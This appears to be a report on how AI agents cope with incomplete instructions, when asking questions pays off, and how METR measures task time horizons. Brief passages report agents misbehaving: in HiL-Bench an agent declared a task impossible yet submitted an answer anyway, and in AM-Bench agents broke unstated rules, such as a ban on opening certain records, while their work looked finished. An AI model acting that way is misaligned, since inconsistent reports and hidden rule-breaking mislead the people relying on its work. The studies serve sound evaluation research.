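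Developers now also train models on tasks with many steps. The recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses about 2,000 simulated tasks in which a model has to plan, call tools, read the results and recover from errors. A program scores only the final state, giving 1 for success and 0 for failure. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes training on coding tasks in about 120,000 environments and reports that the gains carried over to other kinds of task. This training rewards a model for reading a file that contains something it needs to pass the check, but not for respecting a wish that the check leaves out.

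### A test of unstated requirements

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests whether agents satisfy requirements that users expect but never mention, using 205 scenarios based on actions available on an iPhone. In one, the user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so that the two can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. The agent must also combine the stereo channels, so that each person hears both, and correct a balance setting that is skewed to one side. Combining the channels pauses the podcast, so the agent then has to restart it. In one recorded run, an agent checked the settings, fixed both problems and pressed play.

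The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3 per cent of the scenarios and, on average, 72.7 per cent of the individual requirements. These figures understate how well the models would do on ordinary requests, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it. They also dropped any scenario that every leading model failed. The agents could not ask questions. When they met only some of the requirements, it was often because they had acted without first looking for relevant information, such as conflicts in the calendar.

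Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5 passed 44.9 per cent of the scenarios, GPT-5.1 passed 20.5 per cent and GPT-5.2 passed 33.7 per cent. How well a model infers goals may therefore depend on what developers emphasise in training as well as on its general ability. The newest of these models date from late 2025, and more capable ones have since replaced them.

Agents did better on a narrower test in *AURA* (2026), which used 100 questions that don't directly state what the person needs. For example, someone who asks where a colleague is may want to know whether she is free. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well answers covered the unstated need, answers to only the literal question scored 0.223, an ordinary agent scored 0.733, and an agent with a separate step for inferring intent scored 0.804. Most of the improvement over literal answers therefore didn't require the separate step.

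### Where the missing information is

An agent can look for what Maya left out in several places:

- General knowledge from training covers what nearly everyone would assume, such as that she wants the finished report sent and not an early draft.
- Surrounding files and records include her calendar, old emails and the report itself, which may name its readers on the first page.
- A memory of the user holds notes from earlier conversations, for instance that she prefers short covering messages.
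- Standing instruction files contain rules that someone has written once for the agent to read at the start of every job, such as "copy finance in on anything with a budget".
- Questions give it access to what Maya knows and has not written down.

An agent can get some information only by asking. Maya may want to keep the report from sales until she has spoken to their manager, but never have told anyone. Or she may have agreed on the phone this morning that finance should see it first, and no one wrote it down. Even a more capable model could not find either fact in her files. It might guess correctly, but it would have no good reason to be confident. Once she answers, the agent can save a lasting preference in its memory or an instruction file, but the outcome of this morning's call may no longer matter tomorrow.

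### When a question is worth asking

The agent is 85 per cent confident that Maya means design. Suppose that sending the report to the wrong team would take an hour of apologies and tidying up, and that answering a question would take her five minutes. Guessing has a 15 per cent chance of losing 60 minutes, which is nine minutes on average. That is longer than the question would take, so the agent should ask. If it were 95 per cent confident, guessing would lose only three minutes on average and it should go ahead.

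In general, an agent should ask when (1 − *p*) × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the probability that its best guess is right, *L* is the time lost if it is wrong and *c* is the time it takes to ask. With Maya's figures, it should ask whenever it is less than about 92 per cent confident. That threshold would fall to 75 per cent if a mistake took only 20 minutes to fix, and rise to 99.8 per cent if it wasted a 40-hour week.

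An agent that looks for evidence may not need to ask. Suppose it finds that the design team is meeting about the report tomorrow, and such a meeting is 3.4 times as likely if Maya means design as if she means another team. Its confidence rises from 85 to 95 per cent, and it can send the report. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) adds that when several tasks share one supervisor, searching for an answer leaves that person more attention for the other tasks. An agent that does ask can work on something else while it waits.

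In decision theory, the value of information is the expected result of acting with an answer minus the expected result of acting without it. For Maya's agent this is nine minutes, or four after subtracting five for the burden of asking. The policy in *Value of Information* (2026) is to ask the question whose value most exceeds the burden of asking it, and to stop when no question's value exceeds its burden. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people follow a similar rule and ask when acting on their best guess risks a much worse result than acting on the answer.

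*SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' rules, reproduces a less formal version that OpenAI gives its models. The models should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking, and usually attempt the task unless a mistake would be too serious or the request is too unclear. OpenAI's examples of mistakes that are hard to reverse include sending an ex a text meant for a spouse. How often agents ask when they should and whether a system acts on what it knows someone meant are separate questions.

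A real agent has to estimate the probabilities itself. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called REVOIR, in which a language model proposes several things the user might want and scores how well each fits the conversation, so it doesn't need a complete list of goals. REVOIR then simulates the user's answers to possible questions, and asks one only if doing so has a greater expected net benefit than acting at once.

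Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks, with a language model playing users who had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. REVOIR satisfied 49.5 per cent of new users' preferences, and 56 per cent when it also had examples of other users' preferences. So an agent can predict some hidden preferences from what other people like, though many remained unmet. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions.

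The experiments also included a question-answering task in which users could correct a wrong answer afterwards. In that task, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications in total, counting the corrections. Maya's agent could do something similar by preparing the email to design and letting her check it before it is sent. If she can change the address in a minute, she loses a minute to a wrong guess instead of an hour.

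An agent also has to choose which detail to ask about. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) point out that a full description of an image might have to be as long as the list of its pixels, so nobody should want one. If someone asks for a picture of a family having breakfast, the type of wood in the table hardly matters unless the picture is for a furniture catalogue.

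To teach a small language model to ask good questions, researchers took detailed descriptions of images, removed some details and rewrote the rest as ordinary requests. The model questioned a simulated user who knew the full description, and was rewarded for the share of missing details it recovered. The researchers then tested it with 76 people in 456 sessions. The trained model helped people get closer to a reference image than the untrained model did, with fewer questions and in less time. Asking good questions is therefore partly a skill that developers can train without collecting conversations with real people.

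The participants had a reference image, so every question about it had an answer. People who give instructions at work may not yet know what they want. *UserBench* (2025), a set of tests for agents that work with users, assumes that people often make a request before their goal is fully formed, and that the goal changes as they go along. If Maya has not decided whether sales should see the report, the agent has no decision to infer and can only ask her or choose for her.

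## What do AI agents do when instructions leave something out?

An agent that followed the rule for when to ask would first look through the files it has, then guess if a mistake would have minor consequences and ask if it would have serious ones. Researchers can test how closely real agents follow this rule by removing part of the instructions for a task an agent can already do and running the agent again. If it still succeeds, it has found or inferred the missing part. If it fails, researchers can check the record of its actions to see whether it asked and what it assumed.

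### Removing details from tasks that agents can do

The company Scale AI, which produces training data and tests for AI models, has done this systematically. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, took tasks from three existing tests. In MCP-Atlas, agents use a variety of software tools to answer a request. TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software firm, and SWE-Bench Pro asks agents to repair faults in real programs. The researchers chose tasks on which leading models did well with full instructions, or at least got halfway. A language model then split each set of instructions into pieces of four kinds:

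- A *goal* is what to produce, such as a spreadsheet of total earnings.
- A *constraint* is a rule or threshold, such as what counts as a "top" customer.
- An *input* is where to find something, such as which file holds the attendance records.
- *Context* is background knowledge, such as which team is meant in "Send the report to the team".

The language model also gave each piece two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality measured how badly the task would go if the agent used the wrong value, and guessability measured whether the agent could work out the right one. A piece's priority for removal was criticality × (1 − guessability). A required name for the finished file has a priority of 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, because the task fails without it and nobody could guess it. The name of an existing data file has a priority of 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, because an agent might find it by listing the files in a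 folder.

Pu and colleagues removed one or two pieces from each task and ran agents on each altered task several times. They called a removal *outcome-critical* if every attempt failed, *divergent* if some attempts succeeded but the results varied, and *benign* if the agents reliably succeeded. They discarded removals that had created a different but valid task. For example, deleting the ages from a request for all users aged 18 to 34 leaves a valid request for all users. The final set had 285 altered tasks, of which 121 were outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign.

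The table shows how two leading models from late 2025 performed on the MCP-Atlas tasks. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. In half of the tests, the agent could question a simulated user, a language model that had the original instructions.

| Pieces removed | Opus 4.5, no questions | Opus 4.5, could ask | GPT-5.2, no questions | GPT-5.2, could ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
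| None | 100% | – | 100% | – |
| One | 60.5% | 73.7% | 44.7% | 68.4% |
| Two | 38.7% | 80.6% | 40.3% | 77.4% |

Claude Opus 4.5 gained 13.2 points from asking when a request was missing one piece of information and 41.9 points when it was missing two. Both models ended up scoring higher on the requests missing two pieces. This may be a coincidence, since the two groups contained different tasks, or it may be because a request with two gaps is easier to recognise as incomplete.

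Asking questions helped most on outcome-critical tasks, where the missing information mattered most. Opus 4.5 solved 14 per cent of these without questions and 70 per cent with them. It solved 90 per cent of benign tasks without asking. It usually needed only one question, so the person had to supply a sentence or two rather than a full specification. This weakens the claim that an agent needs complete instructions before it can start, although someone still has to be available to reply.

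The results also depended on how often each model asked questions. In the program-repair tasks, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 81 per cent of its attempts, and its success rate rose from 69 to 91 per cent, slightly above its score with full instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11 per cent and did not improve, though its success rate without help was already 79 per cent. In the simulated office, no model improved by more than about seven points.

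### Why a vague instruction can be worse than a missing one

Pu and colleagues also compared different ways of making the same instruction less specific. One office task asked for a spreadsheet's header cells in sky blue and gave the exact colour code. One altered version just told the agent to change the background colour, another asked for "a specific shade of blue", and a third asked for "an appropriate color". Across 233 alterations of office tasks, the model Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 29.6 per cent of the time when the detail was deleted, 27.5 per cent when a generic phrase replaced it and 19.2 per cent when a vague one did.

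One proposed explanation is that deleting a detail can leave a noticeable gap, while replacing it with a vague phrase hides the gap. An instruction that mentions "the file" implies that there is one obvious file, so the agent picks a likely candidate and continues confidently.

A later experiment seems to contradict this at first, but nobody answered its agents' questions, so an agent that stopped to ask what its user wanted normally failed the task. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran five models in four harnesses on 48 tasks, for 20,160 runs in all. Agents succeeded 76.5 per cent of the time with full instructions, 25 per cent when the goal was vague and 12.5 per cent when it was missing.

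To estimate how much answers to the agents' questions would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of every run in which an agent asked a question with that agent's average result under full instructions. Success then rose to 31.6 per cent for vague goals and 36.6 per cent for missing ones. Before the adjustment, agents had done better with vague goals than with missing ones. The order apparently reversed because agents asked more often when they had no goal at all. Agents still did worse when context or constraints were missing than when they were vague.

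Agents behaved differently when the instructions left out a constraint, such as a ban on opening certain records. They finished 77.5 per cent of these tasks, about as many as with full instructions, but they complied with the missing rules in only 4.7 per cent of runs and rarely asked about them. Unlike a missing goal, a missing rule may give an agent no obvious reason to stop, and the finished work can look correct to anyone who checks only the result.

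### How long an answer stays useful

An agent wastes less work if it asks a question before building on a wrong assumption. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) at the accounting firm PwC measured how much less. They ran four models more than 6,000 times on 84 of Scale AI's altered tasks, though one model did only the MCP-Atlas tasks. The agents could not ask questions. The researchers supplied the missing information in a user message, beginning with words like "By the way", after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the steps that the same model normally needed. For comparison, some agents had full instructions from the start and others never received the missing information.

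The table gives the share of tasks solved when the missing piece was the goal.

| When the agent learned the goal | MCP-Atlas | SWE-Bench Pro | TheAgentCompany |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 83% | 20% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 86% | 11% |
| 30% | 50% | 81% | 8% |
| 50% | 44% | 67% | 10% |
| 70% | 39% | 81% | 8% |
| 90% | 39% | 71% | 12% |
| Never | 40% | 46% | 12% |

On MCP-Atlas, where tasks take only 6 to 20 steps, supplying the goal 10 per cent of the way through, after the first or second step, was almost as good as stating it at the start. From 70 per cent onward, supplying it didn't help. In one task the user wanted data suitable for a spreadsheet. Without being told this, all three models in the example produced a file in JSON, a format that programmers use, instead of CSV, which spreadsheets open directly. An agent told at the start wrote a CSV file. When told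 halfway through, two of the three had to discard several steps of work, and by 90 per cent all three had finished in the wrong format.

Information about where to find data lost its value more slowly. Agents that learned it halfway through an MCP-Atlas task succeeded 36 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for those that learned it early and 33 per cent for those that never did. An agent that doesn't know which table holds the customer records can look through the database, and what it learns there is still useful once it gets the answer.

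The study's abstract makes the stronger claim that help after the halfway point is worse than no help, but the study's own figures for SWE-Bench Pro contradict this. Agents that learned a missing goal 90 per cent of the way through still solved 71 per cent of the repair tasks, compared with 46 per cent without it. Late help with constraints and inputs was also better than none. This may be because a program is easy to edit after it is written. The MCP-Atlas column is based on only 18 combinations of task and model, and the SWE-Bench Pro column on 21, so the jumps between neighbouring rows mean little. The simulated office tasks were so hard for these models that timing made no clear difference.

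Gulati and colleagues then let three models decide when to ask questions, in 100 office sessions each. The instructions warned that critical information might be missing and told the agents to ask for it. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43 per cent of the way through and Sonnet 50 per cent, which on a short task would have been too late to make up for a missing goal. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Sonnet but finished fewer tasks, 3 per cent compared with 11 per cent. With so few successes, this is weak evidence about whether GPT-5.2's questions were worth asking.

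### Asking too little and asking too much

An agent can ask too little, by guessing when it needed an answer, or too much, by interrupting people about things that it could have found out or that don't matter. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), also at Scale AI, introduces a test that penalises both. The test uses 150 programming tasks and 150 questions about databases, to which specialists added 1,131 obstacles, about four per task. Some obstacles were missing facts, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" that never defines "quick". Others were ambiguities, or contradictions such as a question about schools in northern California that names southern ones.

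Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if models solved it no more than 5 per cent of the time without asking, so an agent had to ask to pass. At least one model also had to solve it close to 90 per cent of the time when every answer was supplied. A language model played the human colleague and gave the answer only when a question was aimed at one of the obstacles. It replied to anything else with "irrelevant question".

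The score for asking combines two measures. Recall (R) is the share of obstacles that the agent asks about, and precision (P) is the share of its questions that are aimed at an obstacle:

Ask-F1 = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

Suppose a task has five obstacles. An agent that asks 50 questions and uncovers four of the obstacles has a recall of 80 per cent but a precision of only 8 per cent, so it scores 14.5 per cent. An agent that asks just two questions, both good ones, scores 57 per cent, but it misses three obstacles and still fails the task.

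The leading models of early 2026 did badly in different ways. On the database questions, GPT-5.4 solved 86 per cent with full information but 17 per cent when it had to ask for what was missing. It asked fewer than two questions per task on average and found only 23 per cent of the obstacles. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked more than six and found 59 per cent of the obstacles, but almost two-thirds of its questions didn't uncover one. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, finding 61 per cent of the obstacles, but it solved only 39 per cent of the tasks, compared with 91 per cent with full information. On the programming tasks, every model solved less than 10 per cent. In some failed runs, Opus 4.6 wrote that a task was impossible and then submitted an answer anyway.

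These scores understate how well agents asked about missing information, because an attempt succeeds only if the agent clears every obstacle. An agent with a 61 per cent chance of noticing each of four independent obstacles will notice all four in only 14 per cent of attempts, and has a 36 per cent chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. That is close to what Opus 4.6 achieved on the database questions. A moderate improvement in noticing gaps can therefore produce a large improvement in results. At 90 per cent per obstacle, the agent would notice all four in 66 per cent of attempts.

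Agents also discovered many of the obstacles only after they had begun work. When Trinh and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the same database questions without access to the databases, the share of obstacles it asked about fell from 61 to 11 per cent. A user therefore can't always answer all of an agent's questions at the start, and may have to remain available while it works.

### Newer models ask better, but not everywhere

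Much stronger models have since replaced all of these. Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* ranking from early December 2026, given below, shows a large improvement on the same 300 tasks.

| Model | Tasks solved when it had to ask |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder | 79.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.7% |

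Opus 4.6 scores higher in the ranking than in the original study, where it scored 24 per cent over both kinds of task, so the new figures are best compared with one another. Progress was uneven, with Claude Opus 4.8 scoring lower than Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol lower than GPT-5.5. Scale AI has published 200 of the tasks, so developers may have trained their models on similar material. Even so, a rise from under 40 per cent to almost 80 within a year is strong evidence against any fixed limit on how well agents can notice what they haven't been told.

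The agents in that test are told that a well-informed colleague is available to help. In other settings, recent models still ask few questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer on behalf of simulated users with different habits. When the user wanted information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23 per cent of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12 per cent, and no other model did so in more than 5 per cent. Of the 609 questions asked across all models, 24 per cent were about something the user had left out and 53 per cent were about something the user had already stated.

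Even models that ask many questions struggle to choose the right ones. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, gave agents 43 planning problems, such as scheduling drivers, in which only the person in charge knew certain facts about that day, such as that one van had to be back by 10:00. The researchers paired many of these facts with decoys that sounded just as important but made no difference to the best plan, such as a return deadline that another van would meet anyway. The three models that asked regularly uncovered 39 to 52 per cent of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41 per cent of the decoys, so they were only slightly better than an agent asking at random. GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest of them, asked about eight questions per problem, yet its first plan was unworkable on 58 per cent of the problems. When the models received every fact at the start, between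 5 and 28 per cent of their plans were unworkable.

How often an agent asks also depends on the product around the model. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kind of tasks in commercial coding tools, some of which discourage or prevent questions once the work has started. With default settings, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 solved 7 per cent of the tasks. It solved 53 per cent when the researchers added a tool for asking questions and firmly told the agent that it would fail unless it used the tool. Similar changes raised Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, only from 3 to 15 per cent. Claude Code was more inclined to infer answers from the existing code, and it improved most when the instructions forbade that. A firm could put such an instruction in a standing instructions file, although wording that works in one product may help little in another.

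Trinh, Elfeki and their co-workers also trained Qwen3 32B, a much smaller model than the leading ones, to ask clarifying questions. They rewarded it with 0.3 points for each question that addressed an obstacle, deducted 0.1 for each that did not, and added a bonus for the share of obstacles found. It became better at asking and solved more tasks. A version trained only on database tasks also asked better questions about programming, and vice versa. *CLEAT* (2026) describes another trained agent, which asked questions in response to 85.6 per cent of vague instructions. Across clear and vague instructions, it was right about whether a question was needed 84 per cent of the time.

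### Would a person have done better?

None of these studies reports how human workers perform on the same incomplete instructions, so they can't show that agents handle them worse than people do. People would fail some of these tasks too, since no employee could guess the code for one particular shade of blue or follow an unstated rule that custom doesn't suggest. In such cases, the fair comparison is whether a person would have asked for the missing information, and an experienced one often would.

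Other failures do reflect badly on the agent. One of Scale AI's altered office tasks omits the instruction to calculate each employee's total earnings. But it still names the attendance records and pay rates and requires a payroll file with a "Total Earnings" column, so a competent clerk would know to calculate them.

The size of the falls is a poor guide to ordinary requests, because Pu and colleagues preferred to remove details that were critical and hard to guess. They also decided in advance that half of their MCP-Atlas tasks would be ones that agents failed on every attempt once details were removed. Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro all scored 100 per cent with full instructions because the researchers kept only tasks that each model had solved at least once in three attempts. Two models not used in the selection scored 87 and 93 per cent with the same instructions, so some of the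 later failures probably had nothing to do with the missing details.

Simulated users can be more forthcoming than real people. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the person in charge in 79 sessions. After an agent proposed an unworkable plan, 43 per cent of the people's replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact needed to fix it. An ordinary simulated user withheld that fact in only 7 per cent of replies. Agents may therefore get less help from a busy manager than they do in tests with simulated users. In this study, however, the final results were similar. After up to two revisions, 7.6 per cent of plans were unworkable with people and 6.1 per cent with the simulation.

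In other respects the tests are stricter than a real office. Tang and colleagues told their participants to answer only questions about a specific thing, so an agent that asked "any other constraints?" learned nothing. Scale AI's simulated colleague also dismisses questions that are too broad. Such a question is sensible to ask someone who knows the job better, and most people would answer it with whatever came to mind.

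Most of the tests also give no credit for making a reasonable assumption and stating it so that the other person can object, as people often do. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that write research reports, sorts responses to incomplete requests by whether the agent asks, assumes or shows no awareness of the gap. Some agents pointed out the ambiguity and then continued on a stated assumption. If the assumption is wrong, a pass-or-fail test marks the work as a failure, just as it would if the agent had noticed nothing. But stating the assumption may let the person who asked for the report fix the problem by changing one line of the request, when they might otherwise not have found out that anything was wrong.

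## How much work can AI agents finish without further instruction?

An agent with complete instructions may still be unable to finish the job. The argument that the need for detailed instructions limits AI's effect assumes that people have to keep stepping in, so it matters how much an agent can finish without them. An hour spent briefing an agent is worthwhile if the agent can then do a week's worth of a person's work, but not if it can do only ten minutes' worth.

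### How METR measures the length of a task

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, measures tasks by how long they take skilled people. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. When Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed the measure, leading models such as OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, which has three steps:

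1. Professionals do each task while METR times them. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a kind of average that one very slow attempt distorts less than usual. If it has no reliable times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate.
2. An agent gets the same instructions and makes six attempts at each task. A program scores each attempt as a success or a failure, and reviewers look for cheating.
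3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs.

The curve has this equation:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the time a person needs to do the task. The number α reflects the agent's ability, and β sets how much its chances fall each time the task doubles in length. The table shows a hypothetical agent with a 50 per cent horizon of four hours and a β of 0.6.

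| Time a person needs | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 48 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 2 hours | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

This agent's horizon is four hours at a 50 per cent success rate but only 48 minutes at 80 per cent, so a horizon is hard to interpret without its success rate.

A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours. METR reports that agents usually finish several times faster than people when they succeed. The 50 per cent success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, some of which the agent completes far more reliably than others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian,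 2026) reports that, in METR's data, an agent's attempts at the same task all had the same outcome 83 per cent of the time. The figure would have been about 60 per cent if the attempts had been independent, each with the probability of success given by the curve. An agent that fails a task will therefore probably fail it again, which helps people learn which jobs they can hand over.

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and success criteria. The people METR times on them are skilled but new to the project. A time horizon therefore shows how much work an agent can do from a good specification, but is weak evidence of how it would cope with a poor one.

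### From five hours to a working week

In January 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts already looked much too conservative. But she did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks long enough to tell the best models apart, and by May it was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

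METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), added much longer tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks that models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the seven-month doubling time METR first reported.

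The "working week" figure is rough, partly because most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates. This was also true of the long tasks in the previous set, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which included 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of them. The results also depend on which tasks are chosen. When METR moved to that set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model had not changed.

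Other evidence suggests that agents can finish very long software tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) examines how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use agents internally. When progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks. In a test called MirrorCode, agents have to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. They can do this for some programs that would take a person weeks to recreate. In such cases, agents can do a large amount of work from one set of instructions.

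### Is a task that takes twice as long twice as hard?

In METR's equation, every doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption with METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They replaced the straight line in the equation with a flexible curve and checked how well each version predicted results on tasks they had left out of the fitting.

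The flexible curve predicted better. It was close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task was hardly more difficult for AI than a task of a few minutes. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and their correction mostly affects older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

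Their warning about longer tasks matters more for current models. They analysed tasks of up to about 30 hours, which is less than a working week, and they see no reason why the same relationship must hold for longer ones. If two-week tasks turn out to be barely harder than one-week tasks, horizons will jump without much improvement in the models, but if they are far harder, horizons may stop growing even while the models improve.

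The time a person needs is also a poor guide to difficulty in some other fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work that found only a weak link between that time and AI success in video understanding and across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that no existing measure of AI ability has equal units, as a thermometer does, so none can show whether ability is growing exponentially. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that extend the line on METR's chart. It matters less to an employer who wants to know whether an agent can do a particular job, since a trial would answer that without a general scale.

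### Tasks that need judgement

For the November update, METR also gave models some tasks that a program can't score. In one, models designed evaluations of AI that METR could use in its own research. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

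A year earlier, METR had rated every model "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 is now "borderline above the bar". METR does not yet have enough of these tasks to say how quickly models are improving at them. The tasks would also be hard to measure in hours, because a researcher might think of a good evaluation in an afternoon or spend a month on a bad one.

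### What happens on tasks inside AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's agents finish jobs that its own staff give them. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79 per cent of the jobs that involved checking on a model's training, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a model after training.

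The investor Ramez Naam thinks such records show that benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models, greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at an 80 per cent success rate. By Naam's calculations, which Faisal reports, the horizon for real tasks was about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The horizons he derived from benchmarks for the same models were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasters' charts implied.

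The longer horizons in this comparison are estimates rather than METR measurements. Naam took each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and used an estimate of the METR horizon for a model with that score. Either the score or the conversion could be wrong, and METR's direct measurements are already imprecise. Its 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was a little over twice the lower end of the confidence interval. Even if the benchmark figure for OpenAI were too high by the same factor, it would still be about 15 times the internal figure.

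The 16-minute figure also depends on Naam's choice of an 80 per cent success rate. If OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of the tasks that take two to four hours, their horizon at 50 per cent is probably in that range or just below it. METR's working week, if it is also a 50 per cent horizon, is 10 to 20 times as long. That is still a big gap, but the 16-minute figure doesn't mean that agents are useless for longer tasks.

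An 80 per cent horizon is especially sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete. Naam's post also discusses this objection. Suppose that 15 per cent of the tasks researchers give to agents are impossible, perhaps because the idea behind them doesn't work. To succeed at 80 per cent of all tasks, an agent would have to complete 94 per cent of the possible ones. METR's tasks are less likely to have this problem, since people have completed most of them.

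The two kinds of horizon may measure time differently. An engineer who knows a program well might fix a fault in 20 minutes, while a contractor new to it might need three hours. If a company recorded the engineer's time and METR the contractor's, the same job would be nine times as long on METR's scale. Part of the gap could therefore come from experienced staff's knowledge of their own projects.

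None of this removes the gap. OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, and METR warns that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real work. Naam had little or no data from Anthropic, so his figures may not apply to every leading developer.

### Whole jobs judged by people

The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, tests whether AI agents can complete 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. An agent receives the client's brief and files. Human reviewers then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

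The table shows the share of projects that reviewers accepted, as reported in 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news article. Manus was the best agent when the index appeared in October 2025. The last three rows are from the round reported in July 2026.

| Agent | Projects accepted |
|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Cowork | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
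| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |

The best score therefore rose more than sixfold in under a year, though not only because the models improved. In the latest round, a second agent acted as a demanding client, opening the files, comparing them with the brief and sending the work back if it found faults. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models, because it costs more to run. American export controls interrupted its evaluation after 218 projects, but its score would still have been 14.6 per cent if it had failed all the rest.

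A success rate of 16 per cent is too low for a client to hand over projects indiscriminately. The projects were worth about $600 each on average, but if Fable 5 spent its full budget every time, each accepted project would cost about $930 including the failed attempts. Someone would also have to identify the acceptable work. A client who could tell in advance which projects suited the agent would pay much less. Project length would not help the client choose, because agents on this index did not fail more often at projects that took people longer.

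Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, tested agents on its own staff's work, with tasks ranging from planning research to designing graphics. It marked the results against the standards it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of these standards on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

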